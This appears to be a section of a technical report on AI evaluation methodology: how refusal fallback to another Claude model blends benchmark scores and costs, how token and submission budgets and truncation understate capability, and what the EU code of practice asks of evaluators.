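The published scores don't include a verified result on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, declined to do its verified evaluations because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the private test questions. Some other evaluators withheld their own private prompts for the same reason.

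### How much the fallback changed Fable 5's scores

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with fallback to Opus 4.8 enabled. The product switched to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the ten-benchmark index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 came first with 64.9 points, 3.5 more than Opus 4.8 alone.

Because Opus 4.8 answers the diverted tasks in both cases, those tasks should contribute nothing to Fable 5's lead except random variation. The lead must come from the rest:

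blended lead = (1 − d) × lead on the tasks Fable 5 answered

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 diverted 9 per cent of questions to Opus 4.8 and finished more than 7 points ahead of it. If Opus 4.8 ran at the same effort setting as a fallback as it did in its own test, Fable 5's lead on the questions it answered itself was more than 7 / 0.91, or about 7.7 points. The blended score therefore slightly understated the difference between the two models.

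A blended score reflects the named model less as more tasks are diverted to the fallback model. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100 per cent on ProgramBench, so a blended score published under Fable 5's name on that benchmark measures only Opus 4.8.

The share of index tasks that switched models also overstates how often typical users met the fallback. Anthropic put the fallback rate at fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and the share of prompts was probably lower still, because a session can contain many prompts. But an average over all users is a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions, so a biologist using the app would mostly receive Opus 4.8's answers.

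The cost of the index run was also blended, because requests that switched models still counted towards the bill. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that a full run cost 9,940 dollars, against 4,970 for Opus 4.8. The improvement a customer got for the extra money would be larger than the index suggests if their work rarely triggered a switch, and smaller if it often did.

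Vals AI published both a blended score and one that counts refusals as failures. The two differ by only 0.22 points on its overall index, but by 37.6 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, enough to move Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Readers who looked only at the overall index would miss how much the fallback matters on GPQA Diamond.

If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they set limits on the figures Vals AI did not publish. The difference between them is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so at least 37.6 per cent of questions were switched to Opus 4.8. At most 44.4 per cent were switched, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6 per cent of all questions correctly. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on those was at least 55.56 / 62.38, or 89 per cent. By the same reasoning,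 Opus 4.8 answered at least 85 per cent of the switched questions correctly. Fable 5's 94th place reflects how often it refused rather than how well it answered.

### Why the diverted tasks matter

Agents' Last Exam tested Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On about 35 per cent of tasks, the safeguards intervened and Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The paper separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those to which Opus 4.8 contributed. It also reported results for Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently on the same sets of tasks.

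| | Tasks Fable 5 completed alone | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | – | 24.0% |

The pass rate was 5.2 points lower with the switch to Opus 4.8, at 17.6 per cent rather than 22.8. Part of that difference may come from which tasks the safeguards diverted, rather than from the change of model, as in the log of an ordinary cascade.

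A better comparison uses only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 per cent of those, which makes Fable 5's lead 7.0 points. The difference of 5.2 points is smaller because Opus 4.8's pass rate on the diverted tasks was 1.8 points higher than on the others:

22.8 − 17.6 = (22.8 − 15.8) − (17.6 − 15.8)

The diverted tasks may have been slightly easier. GPT-5.5's results are consistent with this, since its pass rate was a little higher on all tasks than on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. Or Opus 4.8 may have benefited from work Fable 5 had done before the switch. Chance could also explain such a small difference. With 100 diverted tasks, for example, a pass rate of 17.6 per cent would have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

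The evaluators can't tell how much switching models lowered the score, because the safeguards prevented them from measuring Fable 5's pass rate on the diverted tasks. They could still check whether Fable 5's work before the switch helped by running Opus 4.8 on those tasks from the start. If Opus 4.8 again passed about 17.6 per cent, the earlier work probably made little difference, but if it passed fewer, that work probably helped.

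The published combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent also doesn't match a simple average across tasks. If 35 per cent of tasks had scored 17.6 per cent and the rest 22.8, the combined rate would be 21.0 per cent. An average of 22.0 would mean that only about 15 per cent of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have weighted tasks unequally, or may not have counted some tasks with a refusal as diverted. Until that is clear, the component scores are more informative than the combined one.

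### How evaluators report later Claude models

Fallback is now a normal part of testing Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 61 on the index, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. These scores use a different scale from June's, when Fable 5 scored 64.9, so only scores from the same edition of the index are comparable.

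The announcement does not give the share of tasks that switched for Opus 5. The omission matters little for the ranking if the share was low. If Fable 5 still diverted 8 per cent of tasks, and would have had the same lead over Opus 4.8 on those tasks as on the others, its score without the fallback would have been only about 0.3 points higher. The omission would matter much more for a benchmark of biology questions.

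The fallback model now depends on which Claude model refused. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the models that may take over a refused request:

| Model that refused | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |

Two evaluators can report different blended scores for Fable 5.1 because they picked different fallback models. On the July index, Opus 5 was 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If that lead held on the diverted tasks, using Opus 5 as the fallback instead of Opus 4.8 would raise a blended score by 0.4 points with 8 per cent of tasks diverted and by 2 points with 40 per cent. A score labelled only "with fallback" omits both the fallback model and the share of tasks diverted to it.

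Enabling fallback does not guarantee an answer either. Anthropic's current documentation describes a default setting that chooses a recommended fallback model, but some categories of refusal have no recommended model, so those requests stay refused. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, so developers have to write the retry into their own software. A blended score can therefore include refusals that the evaluator counted as failures.

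The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has an option that retries refused requests on another Claude model. According to the institute's *Fallbacks*, this option works only through Anthropic's interface. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and when the evaluator submits requests in bulk. Someone who runs the same test with the same settings on Amazon's service will therefore get a score that counts refusals as failures instead of one that combines the two models' results.

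This difference may be substantial for Fable 5.1. AWS's documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1*, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher than on previous Claude models", but does not give a rate. It advises customers to treat refusals as a primary case that their software must handle.

### Recording which model answered

An evaluator can calculate all three scores from one run if the log records which model produced each answer, the answer's grade and cost, and whether the first model refused. An evaluator who has only the final answers and a total score cannot separate the models' results.

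Refusals are easy to miss because Anthropic's interface returns them as successful responses, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Test software that checks only for failed requests would pass the refusal to the grader, which would probably mark it wrong. The evaluator would then publish a score that counts refusals as failures without having decided to count them that way.

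The opposite mistake is to credit the requested model with an answer from the fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to check the usage record, which gains an extra entry when a fallback model runs. They also have to check the reason for stopping, because the fallback model can refuse too. In the Fable 5 tests, Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus 4.8 had worked on.

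For long tasks, one label per task isn't enough. If an agent calls a model 50 times and the fallback handles one call, labelling the whole task as diverted greatly exaggerates the fallback's role. Inspect records the model for each call, so evaluators can compare tasks with one diverted call to tasks with many. The comparison has to account for task length, because a longer task has more calls that could trigger the safeguards.

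Reports need to describe costs in the same detail. On Amazon's service, whether a customer pays for a refused request to Fable 5.1 depends on the category of refusal and on whether the model had begun to answer. For some retries, Anthropic provides a credit towards the cost of loading the conversation into the fallback model's cache. There is no such credit for refusals from Haiku 5.5, so a customer who retries pays that cost in full.

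Outside evaluators can't rely on the name in ChatGPT's menu to know how it produced an answer. OpenAI notes that in Business workspaces, automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance even while Instant remains selected. To test the fast path alone, an evaluator would need to turn off "Higher intelligence" first. To measure the performance that a workspace's users get, the evaluator would need to leave it at those users' setting.

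## How much can a fixed budget understate what a system can do?

A fixed budget can produce a score far below what a model can do, even when the evaluator knows exactly which model answered every question. The test may stop the model before it finishes, or allow only one attempt at a task when a second would have succeeded. To measure this effect, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run and recorded when each success came (McFadyen et al., June 2026).

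### Five runs per task, with and without feedback

The main experiment tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. In FrontierMath, models solve hard math problems whose answers a program can check. In TerminalBench, they complete tasks by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair real software. The other two benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, and HealthBench Hard.

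The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Of the twelve models tested, only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on all seven tests.

In the main experiment, each model made five independent runs at every task under each of two conditions. In the first, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved" after submitting an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the second, the model learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity tests used only the second condition.

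The budget counted every token the model read, wrote or used for reasoning. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier steps and carried on from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a separate model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

### How the success curve is built

For each run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 if none was. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when the first correct answer came. The score at a budget of t tokens, averaged over N runs, is

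S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where the last factor is 1 if the success came within t tokens and 0 otherwise. HealthBench gives partial credit, so there sᵢ is the run's best score.

Suppose a model makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate is 20 per cent for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40 per cent for 5 million and 60 per cent for 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget. The estimate may be slightly low, because a model told of a tighter limit might have submitted its answer sooner.

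A run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall or show the harm that extra computation sometimes does. An earlier correct answer doesn't help a user who asks once and reads the final one, so the researchers also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission. This lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct repair once they had found it.

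### Gains beyond typical budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each curve's height at a typical published limit with its height at their own limit. Published tests of TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or turns instead of tokens, so for those two the researchers worked out how many tokens their own runs had used when the published limit would have stopped them. The gains below are measured from the top of each range and averaged across models, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits.

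| | Tasks | Typical limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
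| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

A typical budget understates these models' scores by about 12 points on two benchmarks and by very little on the other three. The TerminalBench figure, 1.3 points, is small mainly because the largest budget tested is only 37 per cent above the typical one. The TerminalBench gain per tenfold increase in budget is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. An evaluator who used the bottom of the TerminalBench range, 0.9 million tokens, would probably have understated the scores by much more than 1.3 points.

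The two large gains vary so widely between models that some must have gained little and others probably 20 points or more. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 extra problems solved. These problems come from the public set, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so feedback accounts for part of it. Someone asking a hard academic question usually has no one to check each attempt, so the lower figure is closer to what a user could achieve. The gain may also look somewhat too large because the published limit for this benchmark counts only output tokens, while the study's curve also counts input tokens. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference, with gains of 11.9 and 11.4 points.

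### A second limit: the number of attempts

These comparisons allow repeated submissions at both ends, but most published tests that state a submission rule accept only one. The next table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose from the first submission to its highest level.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
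| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |

More tokens added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but allowing more submissions added 13 to 16 points, and nearly all of that gain came within the first four. A model tested with a generous token budget but only one submission could therefore score well below what it can reach. This gap matters most when the user can check the work, as a programmer can by running tests. Otherwise, someone still has to pick the right answer from several. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the gain on some benchmarks.

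The HealthBench gain is less certain because its grader, GPT-4o-mini, was noisy. On submissions where two stronger graders agreed closely, GPT-4o-mini's score was more than 20 points too high for 17 per cent and more than 20 points too low for 18 per cent. Keeping the best of several submissions favours those the grader overrated, so luck probably explains part of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out on average, but this applies to a single submission, not to the best of several. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

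A model can do more with a given budget than even the top of its curve shows. When the researchers split the full budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it, success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. Success on FrontierMath rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, because each run needs a substantial budget to make progress on its problems. All the runs used one simple set of tools and instructions, so a better set-up might raise the scores further.

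### Testing for a plateau

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has found only a lower limit on what the model can do. To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the limit with success at half the limit:

g = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the improvement in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called the remaining growth weak if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat only if the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. A rise from 60.0 to 60.2 per cent over that doubling gives g = 0.7, and a rise to 60.5 gives 1.7.

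Scores on TerminalBench were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models, and scores on the capture-the-flag set were still rising at 50 million for all ten. HealthBench scores levelled off for every model within the typical limit of 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores for five of the six models levelled off between the typical limit and the tested limit.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it could get no further. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but probably because it had already completed most of the attack. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is stuck or that it has nearly finished the task.

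With so few runs, one or two late successes can decide the test's result. Each model made 430 runs on TerminalBench in each condition, and two late successes are enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success gives g = 5.5. The growth on TerminalBench is probably still real, because the average gain beyond 7.3 million tokens is about 11 more successes in each model's 860 runs.

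A flat curve can also result from the rules for ending a run. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98 per cent of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 2 per cent used the whole budget. The curve flattened because the runs had stopped, so a set-up that pushed the model towards new approaches might have produced further gains. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34 per cent of runs used the whole budget.

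### Why newer models may lose more

Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer one scored higher in 14 each on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, and only 8 on HealthBench. Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved the same tasks more reliably. They didn't consistently use fewer tokens.

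On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag challenges, newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, so a small budget can hide part of the progress between generations. Suppose an old model scores 40 per cent with 1 million tokens and 42 per cent with 10 million, while its successor scores 50 and 65 per cent. A test limited to 1 million tokens would show an improvement of 10 points, compared with 23 points at 10 million.

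The evidence is less clear for other limits. Newer models also began to solve tasks at lower budgets, so tests with small budgets do show some of their progress. Repeated submissions tended to help newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because more of their first answers were right. The evidence comes from only two companies' models. Ten were tested on the capture-the-flag challenges, the latest from April 2026, and six on the five main benchmarks, the latest from March 2026.

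Readers can seldom correct for a budget themselves. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 of them (69 per cent) stated no token limit. Twenty-eight did not state how many submissions the model could make. Some gave a time limit instead, but 47 of the 61 gave no time limit.

### Answers that the limit cut short

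On short questions, the limit usually applies to a single response, and most graders mark a response wrong if it ends before the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how large the effect can be by varying only the limit for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.1% |
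| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed the final answer to only seven problems and corrected none. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used them all and accuracy was 8.4 per cent.

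The share of responses that the limit cuts off, called the truncation rate, helps to separate these cases from real failures. If ρ is the truncation rate, the score under a limit is

A = (1 − ρ) × A(finished) + ρ × A(cut off)

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that a model tested on GSM8K with a 512-token limit was right on 99.0 per cent of the questions it finished and 31.8 per cent of those the limit cut short, where the grading software could sometimes recover an answer from the partial text. If the limit had cut off a tenth of the responses, the score would have been 0.9 × 99.0 + 0.1 × 31.8 = 92.3 per cent. If a higher limit then let every response finish and left the already finished ones unchanged, the score would lie between 89.1 per cent, with all the others wrong, and 99.1 per cent, with all of them right. The width of that range equals the truncation rate, so it would be 1 point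 if the limit cut off 1 per cent of responses and 50 points, too wide to be much use, if it cut off half.

The questions a model finishes within a budget tend to be the easier ones, so grading only those can skew its score. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, therefore scored four models in three ways: on all questions, on the questions each model finished, and on the questions that all four finished. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led on MATH-500 across all questions, with about 71 per cent. On the questions that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7 per cent. GPT-OSS led across all questions because it finished more often. That makes it the better choice for someone limited to 4,096 tokens, but its lead is no evidence that it is better at mathematics.

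GPT-OSS came first on GSM8K whether or not cut-off responses were counted. On GPQA, the researchers kept only the questions that all four models had finished. This left 71 of the 198 science questions, because Qwen-3 had run out of tokens on 59.7 per cent of the 198.

A limit that suits one set of questions may be too low for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens and found truncation rates below 1 per cent on MATH-500 for all of them. On the harder AIME problems, the four reasoning models hit the same limit on 7 to 11 per cent of responses.

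Readers can sometimes spot the problem in published figures. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Kimi model with a trillion parameters scored zero on AIME, while Qwen-4B, with about 4 billion, scored 30 per cent. Kimi's responses averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, so a limit of 2,048 almost certainly cut off every one of them. Qwen-4B was allowed 8,192.

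### When a model hits its limit and more tokens don't help

A high truncation rate is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the limit caused the failures. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part of a joint test of AI agents that government institutes from several countries published in January 2026. Two unnamed models attempted capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench and an easier benchmark, Intercode.

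One of them, Model E, used its whole budget on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate of roughly 10 per cent. The other, Model F, reached the limit on only 19 per cent of its failures, because it usually stopped long before.

The testers also estimated scores at smaller budgets by counting a finished run as a success only if its total token use was within the smaller limit. Both models' scores had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was wasting tokens on tasks it could not solve.

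This seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's own capture-the-flag results, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the two tests used different challenges and possibly different models. The joint exercise also only doubled the budget, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, which is a tenth of the institute's largest limit. A model that gains nothing over that range might still solve a few more tasks with 50 million. The result does show that an evaluator has to raise the limit and test again before concluding that it held a model back.

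A single attempt also understated what these models could do on the easier benchmark. Over repeated attempts at the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F had 45 such tasks.

### A stated budget for open problems

Since September 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has published results for a benchmark on which almost every attempt fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, all still unsolved in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

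OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. This estimate is rough because there were so few successes, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 10 per cent. Epoch lists solutions from other attempts separately, and Astra has reportedly solved five problems across all attempts. If that is right, the official score includes fewer than half of the problems Astra has solved. But the extra solutions could come from larger budgets or from more tries, which would require different corrections.

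The 3 per cent may also understate Astra's mathematical ability because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges is an additional burden. A system could find the right argument but run out of money before turning it into a proof that Lean accepts. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems between them, so at least a quarter of the list was solvable.

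### What a tight limit does to a two-speed system

McFadyen and colleagues tested single models, so extending their results to cascades and routers is an inference. In these systems, the escalated path uses far more computation than the default path, so a tight per-query cap would rule it out first.

In the earlier 1,000-query example, the default path alone scores 80.0 per cent, the system 87.6 and full escalation 91.6. If a cap cuts off all 200 escalated answers and the system returns the default path's answers instead, it scores 80.0 per cent. If it returns nothing for those queries, it scores 72.3 per cent, because only the 722.5 right answers among the other 800 count. That score is lower than the default path's alone, about 15 points below the system's uncapped score and 19 points below full escalation.

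Something similar can happen within one model that has a fast and a slow setting. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with half its usual token budget. The model scored 17 per cent when the limit cut its written reasoning short and 53 per cent when it answered without written reasoning. The effect depends on the model. Grok kept 80 to 90 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent of its budget, while OpenAI's model fell to between 10 and 27 per cent.

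A two-speed system could also pass the plateau test too early. Suppose the default path always answers within 2,000 tokens and the escalated path needs at least 50,000. The success curve would be flat between those budgets. An evaluator who tested at 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would find no growth and might conclude that the system had reached its limit, although the escalated path had not yet finished any answers.

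An average budget understates capability less than a per-query cap does, because it still allows some escalations. If the default path uses 1 unit per query and escalation adds 10, an average budget of 2 units allows 100 escalations. If those queries gained as much on average as the original 200, the system would score 83.8 per cent. With a cap of 2 units on each query, it would score 80.0 per cent.

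## When is a fixed-budget score a valid estimate of what a system can do?

A two-speed system has a different score for each way of running it, and all of those scores can be correct. In the 1,000-query example, the default path uses 1 unit per query and escalation adds 10. With a cap of 5 units per query, the system can start the escalated path for 200 queries but can't finish it for any of them.

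| How the test runs the system | Score | Average cost | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 units, unfinished queries count as wrong | 72.3% | 1.8 | How often do users get a right answer if the product returns nothing at the limit? |
| Cap of 5 units, default answer returned at the limit | 80.0% | 1.8 | How often do they get one if the product saves its first answer? |
| No cap | 87.6% | 3.0 | How well does the product do under its own escalation rule? |
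| No cap, every query sent to the strong model | 91.6% | 10.0 | How well can a user do who always gets the escalated path? |

The first two rows use the same computation, so the operator could gain nearly 8 points by keeping an answer the system has already produced. A user who ran both paths and could recognise a right answer would score 93.0 per cent, more than the last row.

An evaluator can also produce scores that aren't useful. Grading only the queries that finish under the cap gives 90.3 per cent, because most of those queries are easy. Forcing escalation while leaving the cap in place cuts off all 1,000 queries, so the score is either zero or the default path's 80.0 per cent, and neither measures the strong model.

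### When the score can stand for reachable capability

A fixed-budget score is a fair estimate of what a system can do only if four conditions hold. The escalated path must fit within the budget, and the evaluator must be able to force every query down that path. The score must have stopped rising by the chosen budget, and the tools and retries must match those a capable user would have.

The truncation rate is the usual check on whether a path fits the budget, but a rate for the whole system can hide a problem in the escalated path. If 5 per cent of queries escalate and the limit cuts off half of those responses and no others, the overall rate is only 2.5 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent did little harm in Verma's test of a single small model, but here a lower rate would mean that half of the escalated responses were unfinished. Evaluators therefore need a separate rate for each path.

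A run may also have one limit inside another. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per run on their five main benchmarks, but limited reasoning within any single call to 16,000. They chose that figure because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, which may not be true of the other benchmarks. A model that needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning in a single call would have hit the inner limit with nearly all of its budget unused.

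If the evaluator cannot force escalation, the strong path's accuracy on the queries the default path keeps is unknown. In the example, the system answers 876 queries correctly under its own escalation rule, and 77.5 of its errors are on queries the default path keeps. Assuming escalation never spoils a right answer, full escalation would score between 87.6 and about 95 per cent. The true score is 91.6 per cent, but the evaluator cannot determine where in that range it falls.

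A low average escalation rate doesn't settle the question either, because users can often request escalation in the prompt or through a menu. In a service with 1,000 equally active users, 999 might have 2 per cent of their queries escalated while one requests the strong path every time and gets it. The average rate would be 2.1 per cent, which is almost no guide to what that one user obtains.

Even without a menu, a user can sometimes reach the strong model by rewording a question repeatedly. If each rewording independently has a 2 per cent chance of escalating, 50 rewordings give a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. A router that relies mainly on topic would treat the rewordings more consistently, so the real chance could be much lower. A quota on the strong model limits a single user, unless that person can open more accounts.

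The evaluator also has to force escalation when checking that the score has stopped rising. Even then, a score that has levelled off under one way of spending the budget can still rise under another. When McFadyen and colleagues let a single run continue, HealthBench scores levelled off early, but splitting the full budget into ten runs and keeping the best raised average performance from 50 to 78 per cent. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with the budget split ten ways, so no single way of spending a budget is best for every test.

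Whether a test should include retries and feedback depends on whether the intended user could check each attempt. A test that includes them could be valid for an intruder, who can see whether a password worked, but misleading for a patient with a medical question, who usually can't check the answer.

Small shortfalls on several conditions can compound, so a test that seems only slightly restrictive in each respect can miss most of what a system can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine aspects of a test, including the tools and the reasoning setting. If each aspect keeps 90 per cent of the achievable performance and the effects multiply, only 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, remains. They acknowledge that the effects are not independent and that a strength in one aspect can make up for a weakness in another, so the calculation illustrates the risk rather than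 estimating its size.

### Why a restricted test normally gives a lower bound

What a user can reach is the best result from any method of using the system that is open to that user. A test tries one method, so apart from sampling error it cannot score higher than the best:

A(tested method) ≤ the largest A(m), over all methods m open to the user

A cap, a missing tool or a rule that keeps queries on the default path lowers the measured score without changing the system's reachable capability, so the score understates that capability by an unknown amount.

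A lower bound can show that a system has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. For example, a developer might decide that a 50 per cent success rate on a set of hacking tasks calls for stronger safeguards. A capped score of 60 per cent would show that the system needs them, provided there are enough tasks to rule out chance. A capped score of 30 per cent would not show that the system can do without them, because it might reach 50 per cent with a larger budget.

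The inequality holds only if the user can also use the tested method. For example, on multiple-choice questions with four options, a system that guesses at random is right 25 per cent of the time. If the evaluator allows five independent guesses and counts any right answer, the expected score is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. If the evaluator also reveals after each guess whether it was right, the system can rule out one option at a time and reach 100 per cent by the fourth guess. Both methods require the answer key, so a user without it would still get 25 per cent.

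Rare successes are harder to classify because they may matter to some users. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task on each run, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 23 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task only if at least two independent runs solve it, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. Their rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, since it removes most one-off successes. But an attacker who can recognise success needs only one, so the relevant figure is 23 per cent for an attacker with five attempts and 92 per cent for one with 50.

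Contamination, where the test includes questions the model saw in training, also invalidates the bound. If a model has memorised a tenth of the test and can solve 40 per cent of new questions of the same kind, it scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 per cent. In a two-speed system, memorised questions would probably also raise the default path's confidence. Fewer queries would then escalate, so the system would appear to use less compute than it would on new questions.

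A lenient grader can inflate a score in the same way, and a strict one can lower it. Verma scored one fixed set of mathematics answers with three automatic rules for finding the final number in the text, and got 54.6, 87.9 and 90.4 per cent. An evaluator who relies on the lower-bound argument therefore needs to check a sample of the grades by hand, looking especially for wrong answers that the grader accepted.

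### What safety rules ask of evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The code is aimed at the capability a model can reach, since its glossary defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that a test can measure the full range "that can likely be attained".

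The third appendix of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting the inference budget, the tools, or the scaffolding (the software that runs the model through a task). They must at least match what relevant attackers could do, and also match the setting in which they expect people to use the model.

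For a two-speed system, these two requirements can call for different tests. A determined attacker would force the system to escalate, while an ordinary app escalates only when the escalation rule is triggered. In the example, the developer would need both figures, 91.6 and 87.6 per cent.

The appendix also requires compute budgets adequate for long enough runs, parallel runs and repeats. Testers must have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but gives no figure for tokens or money. A developer that stops at 1 million tokens and another that stops at 100 million could each argue that its budget was adequate.

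The glossary describes outside groups that might target an organisation as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The elicitation rules have no equivalent figure for people who misuse a model, though evaluators could use one as the budget to test up to.

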